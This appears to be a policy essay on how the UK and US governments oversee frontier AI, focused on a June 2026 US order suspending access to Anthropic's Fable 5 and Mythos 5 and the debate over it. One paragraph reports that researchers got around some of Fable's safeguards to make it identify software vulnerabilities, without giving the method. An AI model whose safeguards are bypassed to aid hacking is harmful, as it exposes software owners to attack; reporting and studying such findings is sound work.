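Britain set up its AI institute quickly because it didn't need new powers to do so. Ministers could place it inside an existing department without waiting for Parliament. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US announced its own institute the same week. LawAI reports that Germany has now established one too. But AISI has no legal right to test a model before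 release, which is why companies could consider withholding new models from it in September 2026.

### The US actions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. Developers could give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using this to create a compulsory licence.

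Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to approved organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

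Export law let the department act without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The restriction may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to a model may not count as exporting it, because a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model itself. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

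Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

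### Capacity or improvisation?

Some observers see the episode as proof that a government can act as fast as AI companies. The government took a leading model off the market three days after launch, and the company changed its safeguards before the model returned. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* argues that this show of power matters more than whether the government was right about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Supporters of oversight can also point to the June order's plan for regular testing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this plan has much of what a compulsory system would need.

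Others think officials were improvising. Bailey (2026) argues in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the country has no reliable way to measure the risks of top models and no agreed process for acting on them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Trump had earlier scrapped a scheme for collecting companies' safety test results.

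However, Anthropic had worked with American government testers for nearly two years, and CEPA reports that both the US and Britain reviewed Fable 5 before its release. This preparation makes the sudden reversal harder to explain.

The evidence about the danger also favours the critics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that even the company's small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check its claims.

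The two views are compatible, since a government can have the power to act quickly without knowing when to use it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this decision arbitrary. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August, but it was still secret in October.

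The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a way for officials to keep acting quickly while limiting mistakes. They would have to publish their criteria, give Congress a written finding of harm within 48 hours, and present new evidence to renew any emergency order after 30 days. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened Fable's 19-day absence, but the written finding would have let Congress see the government's evidence while the model was still offline.
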